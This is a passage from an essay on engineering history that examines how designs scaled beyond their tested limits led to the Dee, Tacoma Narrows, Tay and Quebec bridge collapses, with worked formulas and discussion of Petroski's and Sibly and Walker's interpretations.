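Petroski writes that railways had used trussed girders since about 1830, and that the good service of the early ones led engineers to build "longer and longer spans with lower and lower factors of safety". The Dee bridge had the longest spans of all, by Velez's account nearly 10 feet longer than any earlier trussed girder. In the abstract of a 1994 article in Civil Engineering Magazine, Petroski writes that the bridge was also less rigid than its predecessors.

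Neither of these articles gives a series of figures for the earlier bridges, so we have only Petroski's word that the factor of safety fell steadily. There is better evidence for how low it was by 1846. At the inquest, the engineer Henry Robertson said that established practice was to load a girder to no more than a third or a quarter of its breaking weight, a factor of safety of three or four, and that large girders ought to have a bigger margin than small ones. The largest girders had a factor of 1.5, about half his minimum.

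Stephenson first planned five arches on heavy masonry piers, but the riverbed seemed too weak to bear them, so he changed to two piers and three long spans. Cast iron was cheap, and he had used it successfully for more than a decade. But his formula for girder strength came from tests on much shorter girders with the load directly over the centre line. At the Dee, the timber deck rested on the inner side of the bottom flanges, so every train pulled each girder down on one side. The foundry had also tested the girders, but with steady loads placed evenly, so its tests could not show what a one-sided load would do.

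General Charles Pasley, the government's railway inspector, examined the bridge in 1846 and passed it, although he disliked trussed girders. James Sutherland, whom Petroski quotes in American Scientist, says that Pasley virtually admitted approving it because so many apparently successful trussed girders already existed. At about the same time, the railway sent three coupled trains, weighing roughly 90 tons in total, across the bridge to demonstrate its strength publicly.

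### The collapse and the inquest

There had been warning signs. Before the bridge opened, a crack appeared in one of the castings. Stephenson blamed a manufacturing defect, propped up the girder and had a new section cast. Painters working on the bridge then noticed how far it sagged under trains. One of them used his ruler to measure a sag of five and a half inches on a girder that later broke and had to be replaced. In the foundry's tests, the sag had been about two and a half inches. Stephenson and his staff seem not to have known how much the girders moved, although people on the line knew that the bridge shook.

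Six trains crossed safely on the day of the accident. Stephenson inspected the bridge that morning and worried that cinders from the engines would set fire to the timber deck, as they had on other railways, so he ordered it covered with five inches of broken stone. That evening the 6.15 from Chester was on the third span when the driver felt the rails sinking. He opened the steam fully and got the engine to the far side, but the carriages fell into the river. The *Illustrated London News* account, reproduced by the University of Liverpool, noted with surprise that only the outer girder had given way and that the other girder of the pair was still whole.

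Stephenson told the inquest that the train had left the rails and struck the girder from the side. Several leading engineers supported him, including Joseph Locke, who said the fragments proved a side blow. Locke also objected to iron bridges in general because brick and stone were cheaper and better, according to the newspaper report in Hansard's *Railway Accidents*. Eyewitnesses contradicted the derailment theory, as did Simmons and Walker. Pasley, who had approved the bridge and had already been dismissed by the government, now criticised the arrangement of the ties.

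Robertson brought a calculation. He took each girder's breaking weight as 56 tons at mid-span and allowed a third of it, about 18½ tons, or 37 tons for the two girders under a track. He then converted the other loads into equivalent weights at mid-span, where a load bends the girder most. The deck and a standing engine came to nearly 42 tons, so the bridge was over his limit before anyone spread the stone. The stone added 12½ tons, for a total of about 54. On these figures the factor of safety fell from 2.7 to 2.1 in an afternoon, and Robertson had left out the weight of the girders themselves and any effect of motion. (He put the stone at 25 tons in all. Later writers say 18.)

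The coroner steered the jurors away from finding Stephenson negligent, and they returned a verdict of accidental death. They also declared that the girder had broken because it was too weak for fast trains. They had heard that more than a hundred similar bridges were in use or under construction, and they considered all of them unsafe. They asked the government either to condemn the design or to prove it safe.

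Simmons and Walker had run an engine over the remaining spans. The girders sagged less under a moving engine than under a standing one, which counts against the jury's emphasis on speed, but they also vibrated noticeably. Simmons and Walker concluded that repeated heavy loads weaken cast iron. In response, according to Hansard for 24 June 1847, the Railway Commissioners thought engineers had enough experience of cast iron under steady pressure but, even after fifteen years of service, wanted more experiments before railways relied on it in other conditions.

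A royal commission on iron in railway structures tested full-sized girders and confirmed in 1849 that repeated loading weakened them. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, a fellow engineer of Stephenson's, told the commission that regulation would hold the industry back. By then the railway had propped the Dee girders on timber, which cut each span into three of about thirty feet. Two heavy engines at forty miles an hour now moved the bridge only three-sixteenths of an inch. Stephenson gave up trussed girders and used wrought iron for his next long bridges. The Open University's *Early disasters* adds that he tested his materials more rigorously than before.

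### Buckling or fatigue

Engineers still disagree about how the girder failed. For several decades most of those who re-examined the case blamed buckling. On this view, the load and the ties squeezed the thin top flange lengthwise until it bowed out sideways like an overloaded column, and the girder twisted and broke. The one-sided deck would have encouraged the twist. In 1977 Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker treated the Dee as one of a recurring series of bridge failures, and blamed such accidents on a new type of behaviour that designers had introduced without noticing.

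The formula for a slender column shows why a longer girder might fail in a way that a shorter one did not:

buckling force = π² × E × I / L²

E is the stiffness of the metal, I measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and L is the length free to bow. The force needed to crush a short piece of flange does not depend on L. Going from a single 35-foot casting to a 98-foot girder with the same cross-section therefore leaves the crushing force unchanged but cuts the buckling force to about an eighth. The final step, from the longest earlier girder to the Dee, would have reduced the buckling force by about a fifth. This is only an illustration, since the flange of a real girder is not a free column, but it shows how a failure mode too remote to matter in a small structure can cause a large one to fail.

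Stephenson could hardly have calculated the danger that a girder would buckle sideways. Leonhard Euler had published his formula for the buckling of columns in the eighteenth century, but theories of sideways buckling in beams were developed only at the end of the nineteenth. Stephenson could have found the danger by experiment, loading a full-length girder on its inner flange and watching whether it twisted.

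In 2004 two materials engineers, Peter Lewis and C. R. Gagg, proposed a different cause, fatigue, in which repeated loads lengthen a crack until the metal breaks. The girders had an ornamental moulding, a cavetto, in the angle between the upright web and the bottom flange. Joiners used the same moulding in houses, and the carpenters who made the moulds for the iron may have added it as decoration. Lewis and Gagg made a scale model of the girder in a polymer, bent one side of the bottom flange to imitate the deck, and looked at it in a polariscope, which uses polarised light to make stress visible. The stress was concentrated at the sharp corners of the moulding, where a small flaw could have grown into a crack as trains passed.

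In 1843 the Scottish engineer William Rankine had already argued that railway axles broke at abrupt changes of shape and that makers should round them off. But he was writing only about axles, and most engineers believed that use turned the fibres of iron into weaker crystals, which gave them reason to worry about old iron but not about the shape of a moulding on new iron. Pasley or Stephenson could have been alert to the danger of repeated loading in 1846, especially after a girder cracked, but it would be harsh to blame them for not suspecting the moulding.

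The evidence does not settle how the girder failed. Robertson saw metal bulging at the top of the broken girder, which suggests that the top flange gave way under compression. Thomas Jones, a publican watching from another bridge several hundred yards away, swore he saw a crack open from the bottom. Both could be right, since a girder whose top has buckled will also tear open below. Parts of the girder were lost in the river, and Petroski warns that investigators can seldom prove this kind of explanation once the structure has gone.

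Simmons and Walker did record one fact that favours fatigue. Much heavier trains had crossed earlier without harm, so either the girder had weakened since then or the weight of the new stone made up for the lighter train. Six months may have been long enough for fatigue, since the royal commission's cast-iron specimens tended to break after fewer than 900 repetitions of a moving load, according to Velez. If six trains a day was typical, the bridge had carried about 1,200, perhaps half of them on the track that failed. The comparison is loose because the number of repetitions needed to break the iron depends on how heavy each load is.

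The value of the safe crossings as evidence depends on why the girder failed. If it buckled, each safe crossing was sound evidence that it could bear the same load in the same position again, and the danger came from adding weight. If a crack was growing, each crossing left the girder slightly weaker, and the parade of trains in 1846, which seemed to prove the bridge safe, could have helped to damage it.

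### Did success hide the weakness?

Petroski has made the Dee the standard example of how success can hide error. His chapter on it in *Design Paradigms*, *The Design and Collapse of the Dee Bridge* (1994), has the subtitle "A Paradigm of Success Masking Error". In his account, designers of a new kind of structure are nervous, so they start with a generous safety margin. When the structure works, they take this as proof that their method is right. Clients want cheaper bridges and designers want more elegant ones, so the next bridge has less material or a longer span. The early margin hid a weakness in the design, which nobody discovers until the margin is gone. *Design as Obviating Failure* concludes that engineers attempting something new should study past failures in preference to past successes, because only a failure shows them what to avoid.

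The best evidence that this happened at the Dee is Pasley's admission, which doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a broken casting. He was an expert who set aside his own technical objection because other bridges had stood, but those bridges were shorter. Stephenson also defended himself by pointing to the many smaller bridges of the same type that he had designed.

Other facts fit less well. The riverbed forced Stephenson to use long spans, and the price of wrought iron gave him a reason to economise that had nothing to do with confidence. Grace's Guide reports that others had heavily criticised the design before the collapse, for using cast iron over such a length and for the position of the ties. Sutherland's phrase "group myopia" describes many of the leading engineers but not all of them. By the working rule Robertson quoted, the castings were plainly too weak on their own, so Stephenson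 could have seen, without foreseeing buckling or fatigue, that he was relying on ties whose contribution he could not calculate.

Choosing cases by how they ended is also misleading. Engineers often trim margins, and they are usually right to, because early designs often contain more material than they need. A history of only the trimmed designs that fell will always seem to show that trimming leads to collapse. The Dee bridge was one of more than a hundred similar bridges, and a fair test would have to include the rest.

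The records for part of such a test may exist. After the accident the Railway Commissioners asked the companies for details of their iron bridges, and most replied. The replies fill three volumes at The National Archives in Kew, listed as *Railway Commissioners Returns and Plans of Iron Bridges*. Someone could calculate the factor of safety of each trussed girder and plot it against the date. If the factors stayed level until the Dee, Petroski's story of gradual erosion would be wrong, and Stephenson would simply have made one bad extrapolation. If they fell, someone would still have to find out whether designers had used less iron or engines had grown heavier on unchanged bridges. Heavier engines would have reduced the margin without anyone becoming overconfident.

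If Lewis and Gagg are right that the moulding caused the collapse, shorter girders with the same moulding and equally high stress should have cracked too. Length would have mattered only because it helped to raise the stress. Records of cracked girders on short spans would therefore weaken the claim that scaling up the design exposed its flaw.

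## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940

Robert Stephenson designed the Dee girders using a formula from much shorter beams, with no theory of how a long one might twist. The engineers who planned a suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows, in Washington State, in 1938 were far better equipped. They had a correct mathematical theory of such bridges, which their profession had already used on some of the longest spans in the world. The bridge opened on 1 July 1940 and fell into Puget Sound on 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its girders and cables could easily withstand the steady push of such a wind, but its designers had calculated no other effect of wind.

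### Deflection theory

In a suspension bridge, two main cables pass over towers and hold up the deck with vertical hangers. A cable changes shape when the load on it changes, so a lorry a quarter of the way across pulls the cable down there and lets it rise on the far side. Builders limit this movement with a stiffening truss, a deep steel framework along each edge of the deck, which spreads the lorry's weight over a longer stretch of cable.

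In the 19th century, engineers calculated the bending in the truss as though the cables kept their original shape. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan showed how to include the change. When the deck sinks under a load the cables sink with it, and their enormous pull resists further movement. In simplified form:

bending in truss = bending if cables kept their shape − (cable pull × distance deck sinks)

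Most of the pull comes from the weight of the deck and the cables themselves:

cable pull = (weight per foot × span²) / (8 × sag)

The sag is how far the cables dip between the towers. At Tacoma the span was 2,800 feet and the sag 232 feet, and WSDOT's *1940 Narrows Bridge*, a history by the state's transport department, gives the weight as 5,700 pounds per foot. The cables' pull comes to about 24 million pounds, so they relieved the girders of 24 million foot-pounds of bending at any point where the deck sank by a foot. A heavy deck therefore takes much of the bending off the truss, and the designer can use a slimmer one. Flatter cables have a similar effect, because a smaller sag also raises the pull.

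Leon Moisseiff, an engineer working for New York City, translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge of 1909. The savings were large. The Williamsburg Bridge, the last major bridge to rely on the old method, had a 40-foot truss, while the Manhattan Bridge had a 25-foot truss (Griggs, 2022, *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). Othmar Ammann left out nearly all the stiffening on the George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931 with a span of 3,500 feet.

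Clark Eldridge, a Washington State engineer, first designed the Tacoma bridge with a 25-foot truss, at an estimated cost of $11 million. The federal Public Works Administration, which was to pay much of the bill, thought this too expensive, and the state hired Moisseiff, who offered a bridge for $7 million. He lengthened the main span from 2,600 to 2,800 feet, flattened the cables and replaced the truss with solid steel girders eight feet deep. He had consulted on several famous bridges but had never been the principal designer of one.

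### Heavy compared with traffic

Three engineers reviewed Moisseiff's design for the state in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, and wrote that they had full confidence in him. They noticed that the deck was extraordinarily narrow, with a span 72 times its width, and admitted this was without precedent. But they thought it "should give no concern", because they believed deflection theory had shown that the only limit on narrowness was how far the deck could blow sideways without frightening drivers. They thought the span could have been even longer.

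They reasoned that the need for a truss depends on the sag of the cables and on the ratio of the bridge's own weight to the weight of its traffic. At Tacoma the bridge's own weight accounted for about six-sevenths of the stress in the cables, and the sag was small. They pointed to the George Washington Bridge as proof that such a bridge could do without a deep truss.

| Bridge | Opened | Main span (feet) | Width (feet) | Span ÷ width |
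|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 1931 | 3,500 | 106 | 33 |
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 | 90 | 47 |
| Bronx–Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 | 74 | 31 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | 39 | 72 |

The George Washington Bridge was a poor precedent because its deck was both wide and heavy. Brady, an engineer who investigates structural failures, gives its weight as 31,000 pounds per foot, against less than 6,000 at Tacoma. By the formula above, the George Washington's cables pulled roughly four to six times as hard as Tacoma's for any usual sag. The Tacoma deck was heavy only relative to two lanes of light traffic. That is the right comparison for predicting how far lorries will bend a bridge, but the force of the wind does not depend on traffic.

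Engineers had also wrongly believed that the winds that had wrecked small suspension bridges could not endanger large ones. This belief depended on long bridges being heavy, but nobody had stated that condition, because every very long bridge had met it until the late 1930s.

One reviewer, T. L. Condon, wrote that he did not claim to be qualified to check a long suspension span, but the bridge's unusual narrowness bothered him, and he recommended that the state consider widening it before awarding the contract. The state adopted Moisseiff's design unchanged. Traffic surveys did not justify more than two lanes, and Eldridge complained that officials with no money of their own had to do as the lenders told them. The state wanted a cheap bridge because it lacked money, and the reviewers' report shows why competent engineers thought this one was safe.

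### What Roebling had known

Ten suspension bridges in Europe and the United States fell or suffered serious damage in windstorms between 1818 and 1889. Engineers of the time knew this well. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, regarded wind as the worst enemy of suspension bridges and studied the failures systematically before building his own. Petroski, in American Scientist, quotes Roebling half-apologizing for dwelling on the weak points of suspension bridges, which he said he did only to show "how much caution is necessary".

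Roebling relied on weight, stiffness, trusses and stays for his railway bridge at Niagara in the 1850s, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Success and Failure in Engineering*, a report of a lecture by Petroski. The stays were straight cables running diagonally from the towers to points along the deck, and they checked any wave before it could build up. Neither Roebling nor his contemporaries could calculate how wind shook a deck, but he knew from the wreckage of earlier bridges what sort of deck it destroyed, and he put in several independent safeguards.

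Later designers removed both the stays and the truss. They considered the stays redundant, but the truss had a more complicated history. Buonopane and Billington (1993) argue in *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940* that engineers adopted it largely because they had seen wind move early bridges. The theories that followed, however, treated the truss as a beam for spreading loads. An engineer who worked only from the equations would think the truss was there to carry traffic. When better equations showed that a heavy deck hardly needed a truss for that purpose, he could remove it without realizing that it also resisted wind.

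By the 1930s leading designers blamed earlier bridge collapses on heavy traffic and bad workmanship. WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* quotes the historian David Billington, who found "almost no recognition that wind created vertical movement at all". Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, published a survey of a century of wind failures. He wrote that the bridge's motions had seemed new and strange to modern engineers, but that the profession had "simply forgotten" such difficulties.

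Engineers who remembered the old knowledge would have known that light, flexible decks were dangerous, but not how heavy or wide a deck had to be to be safe. Eldridge's 25-foot truss was a conventional answer, and engineers who have since studied his design believe it would have withstood the wind that destroyed Moisseiff's bridge.

### Warnings on other bridges and at Tacoma

By the end of the 1930s, the decks of several new suspension bridges were moving in ways their designers had not expected. The Golden Gate Bridge undulated slightly in the wind, and the Thousand Islands Bridge between New York State and Canada moved enough to alarm engineers. Ammann and Moisseiff's Bronx–Whitestone Bridge bounced too, as did a bridge in Maine that Moisseiff had designed with David Steinman. Engineers added cables to limit the motion but disagreed about whether to run them from the tops of the towers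 to the deck or from the bottoms of the towers to the main cables. Ammann and Moisseiff in particular had the evidence to doubt the slender deck, but they and their colleagues treated the motion as a separate nuisance on each bridge.

At Tacoma the deck began to move while workers were still laying it. Moisseiff assured the contractors that this was not a problem. David Glenn, the Public Works Administration's engineer on the site, refused to accept the finished bridge because of what he called faults in the design, but his superiors overruled him. After the opening, the deck sometimes rose and fell by four feet in very light winds. Motorists came for the ride and saw approaching cars disappear behind the waves in the road. People called the bridge Galloping Gertie.

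The authorities tried to reduce the motion. Before the opening they had fitted hydraulic buffers between the deck and the towers, and they added short inclined stays at the middle of the span. They also used cables to tie the side spans to concrete blocks, which the American Physical Society (APS) puts at 50 tons each, but the cables soon snapped. When they asked Moisseiff for advice, he said he had seen similar but smaller movements on his other bridges, and he had no remedy to suggest. They also hired Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to study the motion on a 54-foot model. He recommended either drilling holes in the girders or covering their flat sides with a rounded casing, and the authorities ordered steel for the casing in early November.

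Even Eldridge, who had opposed the design, told a newspaper that the bouncing was harmless. He argued that the centre span could rise or fall by ten feet or more as the temperature changed, so a four-foot bounce could not strain it. But he was applying a rule for still structures. A span that warms up moves slowly, in one long curve, whereas the wind was bending this deck into several shorter waves many times a minute. Even so, he was nearly right about the bounce. The official inquiry later found that it had at times caused high stresses in the girders, but found no evidence of structural damage. A different motion, which nobody had yet seen on the bridge, destroyed it.

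### How a steady wind shook the deck

Early on 7 November the wind was blowing at about 38 miles per hour and the deck was moving in its familiar waves, about three feet high, 38 times a minute. Just after ten o'clock the motion suddenly slowed to 12 cycles a minute and the deck began to twist. One edge rose as the other fell, and the two halves of the span turned in opposite directions, until the roadway tilted by about 45 degrees each way. Three people crawled to safety, leaving a dog in one of the cars. Shortly after eleven the girders buckled, hangers snapped and most of the main span fell. Farquharson and others filmed it.

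Physics textbooks made the film a standard example of resonance, in which a force that repeats at an object's natural frequency builds up a large movement, as well-timed pushes do on a swing. Billah and Scanlan (1991), in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks*, objected that the wind supplied no such force. The best candidate was vortex shedding, in which air passing a blunt object forms whirls, or vortices, that break away alternately from the top and bottom at a regular rate. But in a 42-mile-an-hour wind the Tacoma deck would have shed vortices about once a second, and it was twisting once every five seconds.

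The alternative is self-excited motion, in which the movement itself creates the force that sustains it. Green and Unruh (2006), in *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge*, compare it to a bowed violin string. The bow moves steadily, and friction between bow and string weakens as their relative speed increases. That speed is lower when the string moves with the bow than when it swings back, so friction pushes the string forward more strongly than it resists the return. Over each full swing, the bow gives the string more energy than it takes away.

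Damping is whatever removes energy from a vibration, such as friction in a bridge's joints, and it normally makes the vibration die away. A source that feeds energy in, as the bow does, is negative damping. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a simple version of Billah and Scanlan's mathematics, which amounts to this:

size of swing at time t = starting size × e^((a − b)t / 2)

Here b measures the structure's damping, and a measures the energy the wind supplies to the moving deck and increases with wind speed. When a is smaller than b, every disturbance fades. Once the wind is strong enough for a to exceed b, even a tiny twist grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. If each swing were 5 per cent bigger than the last, the twisting at Tacoma would have doubled in a little over a minute.

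The formula also shows how weight had protected the earlier bridges. The quantity a is a force divided by the mass it moves, so a given wind has less effect on a heavy deck. Width also helps, because mass far from the centre line is harder to rotate. The critical wind speed, at which a equals b, is therefore much higher for a heavy, wide deck than for a light, narrow one. For the George Washington Bridge, it was evidently higher than any wind the bridge encountered.

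The formula does not explain how wind could feed energy to a twisting deck. Decades after the collapse, the engineer Allan Larsen supplied a mechanism, which Green and Unruh develop. When the deck passes through level with its windward edge rising, air flowing over the top of the solid girder curls into a vortex behind it. The low pressure inside the vortex pulls the rising edge further up. The vortex then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind's speed. If it has passed the middle by the time the front edge begins to fall, it pulls up the back half, which is now rising. Half a cycle later the same thing happens underneath the deck.

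In a slower wind the vortex is still near the front when the front is falling, and it pulls against the motion. Larsen calculated that the two effects balance when the vortex takes exactly one full cycle to cross:

critical wind speed = 4 × deck width / time for one cycle

For a deck 39 feet wide that twists once every five seconds, this gives a wind speed of 31 feet per second, or about 21 miles per hour. The wind on 7 November was twice as fast. At that speed a vortex would have crossed the deck in about two and a half seconds, or half a cycle, so it would have been lifting a rising edge for nearly the whole crossing.

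A small piece of direct evidence supports this account. In a few frames of the film, dust from the breaking concrete let Green and Unruh see a large vortex moving across the roadway. They found that Larsen's model matched wind-tunnel measurements near the critical speed but not at much higher speeds, such as that of the wind at Tacoma. Their own version, in which the vortex grows while the front edge rises, fits the measurements at higher speeds too. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because they scaled the model's overall strength to match the data and chose the balance between its two parts from computer simulations.

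The timing is another difficulty. The wind blew well above 21 miles per hour for hours before ten o'clock without twisting the deck. The official inquiry blamed a metal band that clamped the mid-span stays to the north cable. When the band slipped, the cable divided into two unequal lengths and the deck could twist in opposite directions on either side of the middle. The stays had presumably prevented this motion until then. Others have suggested that the hangers went slack and let the deck jump into a larger motion, but Farquharson walked out on the twisting bridge and reported that the hangers were taut.

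Whether the cause is resonance or negative damping matters when deciding if a bridge is safe. Resonance occurs near a particular wind speed and fades on either side, so an engineer might reasonably hope that a deck that moves in a light wind will be steady in a strong one. With negative damping, the motion starts at a threshold wind speed and gets worse above it. Both may have occurred at different times. Vortices break away more slowly in lighter winds, so they could have matched the frequency of some of the deck's gentler waves during the summer. If so, the engineers could have learned very little about the twisting from four months of galloping.

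### The inquiry and the replacement

The Federal Works Agency appointed Ammann, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and the engineer Glenn Woodruff to investigate. Ammann had used deflection theory on his own bridges, so he was partly judging his own practice. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Kármán and Woodruff, 1941), appeared within five months. In its fifteen conclusions, which Griggs (2022) prints, the investigators were candid about the profession but gentle with individuals. They wrote that the bridge was well designed against steady forces, but was far more flexible than any other long suspension bridge and had little capacity to absorb dynamic forces. Tests of stiffness under steady loads, they noted, "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces". They thought the federal agencies had been right to trust the consultants' reputations. Steinman,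 a rival designer, said that the whole profession shared the responsibility. Moisseiff said he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse", and he died three years later without designing another bridge.

The panel doubted that the remedies under way could have saved the bridge. The evidence on the rounded casing was inconclusive, and some of it suggested that the casing would have made the twisting worse. The authorities had ordered the casing to stop the vertical bounce, the only fault they knew about.

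The most useful part of the inquiry was a set of wind tunnel tests at the California Institute of Technology. Researchers set a model of the deck twisting and measured how quickly the motion died away or grew at different wind speeds. Above a critical speed the damping became negative and the twisting grew, and it grew faster as the wind speed increased. Within months of the collapse, engineers could therefore find the critical speed of a proposed deck by experiment, although nobody could yet explain how the air made the twisting grow. Engineers could have run an equivalent test before construction with only a model and a fan, if someone had thought the question worth asking.

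The panel concluded that engineers knew enough to build safe suspension bridges of any feasible span, and that further research would mainly make them cheaper. The state followed the cautious part of this advice when it replaced the bridge. The new bridge opened in October 1950 and still carries traffic. It has open trusses 33 feet deep, a wider deck, and steel gratings in the roadway that let air through. Griggs remarks that, apart from the gratings, it resembles the bridges engineers built before deflection theory.

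By Scanlan's account, research on wind and long bridges was intense in the 1940s, lapsed for about a dozen years, and revived in the early 1960s. The United States now requires a wind-tunnel test of a three-dimensional model for every bridge with federal funding, and designers streamline the decks, stiffen them against twisting, or do both. They still use deflection theory to calculate what traffic does to the cables, and run a separate analysis for the wind.

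## Sibly and Walker's thirty-year pattern of bridge failures

In 1977 Paul Sibly finished a doctoral thesis at the University of London, *The Prediction of Structural Failures*. He wanted to know whether anyone could predict the accidents that happen when engineers stretch an existing method of design or construction to fit a new situation. He and his supervisor, A. C. Walker, then published an article that placed the Dee and Tacoma Narrows collapses in a series of bridge disasters that came roughly thirty years apart.

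Brady (2013) writes in *The 30 year failure cycle* that Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents. In a small group of them, a type of bridge that engineers had used for years and thought they understood turned out to have a serious weakness. Sibly's thesis concentrated on four bridges and only briefly discussed a fifth, at Milford Haven in Wales, which had fallen in 1970. The causes below are those Brady takes from the article. Others have since proposed fatigue as the cause of the Dee failure.

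| Year | Bridge | Type | Years since previous | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Trussed cast-iron girder | – | Girder buckled sideways |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | 32 | Wind, among other factors |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | 28 | Steel columns buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | 33 | Motion driven by wind |
| About 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales; West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | 30 | Thin steel plates buckled |

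### How a sound rule stops working

According to Sibly and Walker, each designer had given his bridge the strength that the accepted method required, but the bridge then behaved in a way the method did not cover. They thought this happened because some factor had mattered little in the early, small bridges of the type, so designers could safely leave it out. As the bridges grew, that factor came to decide whether they stood. By then engineers had forgotten the basis of the method and its limits, and somebody eventually "extended the design method once too often".

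*Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), a chapter of Petroski's *Design Paradigms*, lists the conditions Sibly found in the years before each collapse. Spans were growing, bridges were becoming more slender, engineers were gaining confidence in their calculations, or factors of safety were falling, and usually several of these happened at once. There were typically warning signs too, but designers seldom took them seriously.

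An invented column shows how this can catch a careful engineer. Suppose that a column of a certain thickness crushes at 100 tonnes, whatever its length. It can also buckle, and at 5 metres long it would take 400 tonnes to make it do so. As in the formula for the flange at the Dee, the buckling load falls with the square of the length:

buckling load = 400 tonnes × (5 metres / length)²

The column fails at whichever load is lower.

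| Length (metres) | Crushes at (tonnes) | Buckles at (tonnes) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1,111 | Crushes at 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | Crushes at 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 204 | Crushes at 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | Either, at 100 |
| 15 | 100 | 44 | Buckles at 44 |

Suppose an engineer tests columns up to 7 metres long and every one crushes at 100 tonnes. Length seems to make no difference, so the engineer adopts 100 tonnes as the rule. The experiments are sound and the rule is right for every column tested, but a 15-metre column would fail at less than half that load. Another fifty tests on short columns would only have made everyone more confident in the rule.

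A factor of safety can hide the error. With a factor of three, the engineer would put 33 tonnes on the 15-metre column, which would stand with a real factor of 1.3. Engineers would count it as another success for the rule. If the next designer reduced the factor to two, the load would rise to 50 tonnes and the column would buckle. People would probably blame the smaller factor, although the rule had stopped working at 10 metres.

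Real columns are never perfectly straight, so the change from crushing to buckling is more gradual than in the table. As the length approached 10 metres, columns would bow visibly before they failed, and they would fail at somewhat less than 100 tonnes. An engineer who measured the sideways movement as well as the breaking load would have a warning. The person who ran the tests also knows that none of the columns was longer than 7 metres, but other people later copy the 100 tonnes into a handbook without the lengths.

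### The Tay Bridge, 1879

The Tay Bridge carried the North British Railway over the wide estuary at Dundee. It was the longest bridge in the world when it was finished in 1878. In late December 1879, a storm blew its highest and longest girders into the river, along with a train. Petroski, writing in American Scientist, puts the number of passengers at 75. The court of inquiry blamed the cross bracing (the diagonal bars that stiffened the structure against a sideways push) and its fastenings.

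The engineer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what the bridge may have met that night. If so, a safety factor of four applied to his figure would not have been enough. Wind was probably not the only cause. Researchers who enhanced photographs of the wreckage found many broken lugs, the projections that held the ends of the bracing bars. They concluded that the bridge had been loose and had swayed under passing trains until the lugs failed by fatigue. The president of the inquiry had called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained".

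The Tay collapse fits Sibly and Walker's explanation rather poorly. Wind does matter more to a long, high bridge than to a short, low one, so in that sense a secondary factor had grown. But none of the Tay's spans was longer than those engineers had already built. Wind had also wrecked several suspension bridges in Britain, so Bouch knew about the danger. He badly underestimated the load, and poor workmanship and maintenance probably made the result worse.

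### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

Bouch had been planning a bridge over the Firth of Forth, near Edinburgh, but he lost the commission after the disaster. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker built a massive cantilever bridge there instead. In a cantilever bridge, two arms reach out over the water from piers, each balanced by another arm behind it, and a shorter span hangs between their tips. Engineers elsewhere admired the Forth Bridge and copied the type. One copy, over the St Lawrence near Quebec, was to have a main span of 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's.

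The consulting engineer was Theodore Cooper, one of the leading American bridge builders. According to UNC Charlotte's account, he lengthened the span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet in 1900, partly to avoid building piers in deep water, and neither the bridge company nor the manufacturer recalculated the weight the steel would have to carry.

Weight is one factor that grows with scale. If an engineer enlarges every dimension of a bridge by the same proportion, its weight increases with the cube of its length, but the cross-section of its steel increases only with the square. The stress from its own weight therefore rises in proportion to its length, so scaling a bridge up from 1,600 feet to 1,800 raises that stress by an eighth. Petroski (2006) notes in an article for the American Institute of Steel Construction that Galileo opened his *Two New Sciences* with stories of large ships and obelisks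 that broke because builders had simply enlarged smaller ones.

By the time someone noticed that the designers had underestimated the bridge's weight, much of the steel was already in place. Cooper estimated that the stresses would be about 7 per cent higher and accepted them. The royal commission that investigated the collapse found that the main parts weighed between 18 and 30 per cent more than the designers had assumed, and said this error alone was enough to condemn the bridge. Cooper had also set the permitted stresses higher than anyone had before. The government's bridge engineer questioned them but deferred to him because of his reputation.

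The part that failed was a lower chord, one of the huge steel columns along the bottom edge of the framework. It consisted of four ribs, each built up from layers of plate. Diagonal strips called latticing were riveted across the ribs to make them act as one thick column. In a perfectly straight column carrying its load evenly, there would be no force on the latticing. Once the column bows slightly, the latticing has to stop the ribs from sliding past one another, and the force on it grows with the bow. When the commission had one-third-scale models tested, the latticing rivets sheared explosively and the column buckled immediately afterwards.

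Cooper had ordered extensive tests of the bars that would be in tension but none of the columns, and later said that no machine could have tested the columns. When the company found money for tests, he turned them down because the project had already lost too much time. A contemporary quoted in Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* observed that engineers had applied rules proved on ordinary columns to enormous ones, and asked, "Have we the confirmation of experiment as a warranty?"

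Warning signs appeared all summer. In June some joints between chords would not close, and in August several chords had visible bends. Norman McLure, Cooper's young on-site inspector, was fairly sure they had bent under load. The manufacturer's chief designer insisted they were already bent when they left the workshop, although he had not seen them. Cooper suggested a hanging beam had struck them, but McLure looked for signs of a blow and found none. In less than two weeks the bend in one chord grew from three-quarters of an inch to two and a quarter. A few workers were worried enough to stay home.

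On 27 August a foreman stopped the work, but it resumed the next day, partly because the company feared losing its men for the season. McLure took the train to New York to see Cooper, whose poor health had kept him from visiting the site while the steelwork was being built. On 29 August Cooper telegraphed the manufacturer's office in Pennsylvania to add no more load. McLure had promised to wire the site as well, but in his hurry he forgot. The manufacturer's engineers met that afternoon and decided to wait until morning. At about the time their meeting ended, the southern half of the bridge fell into the river. Of the 86 workers on it, 11 survived.

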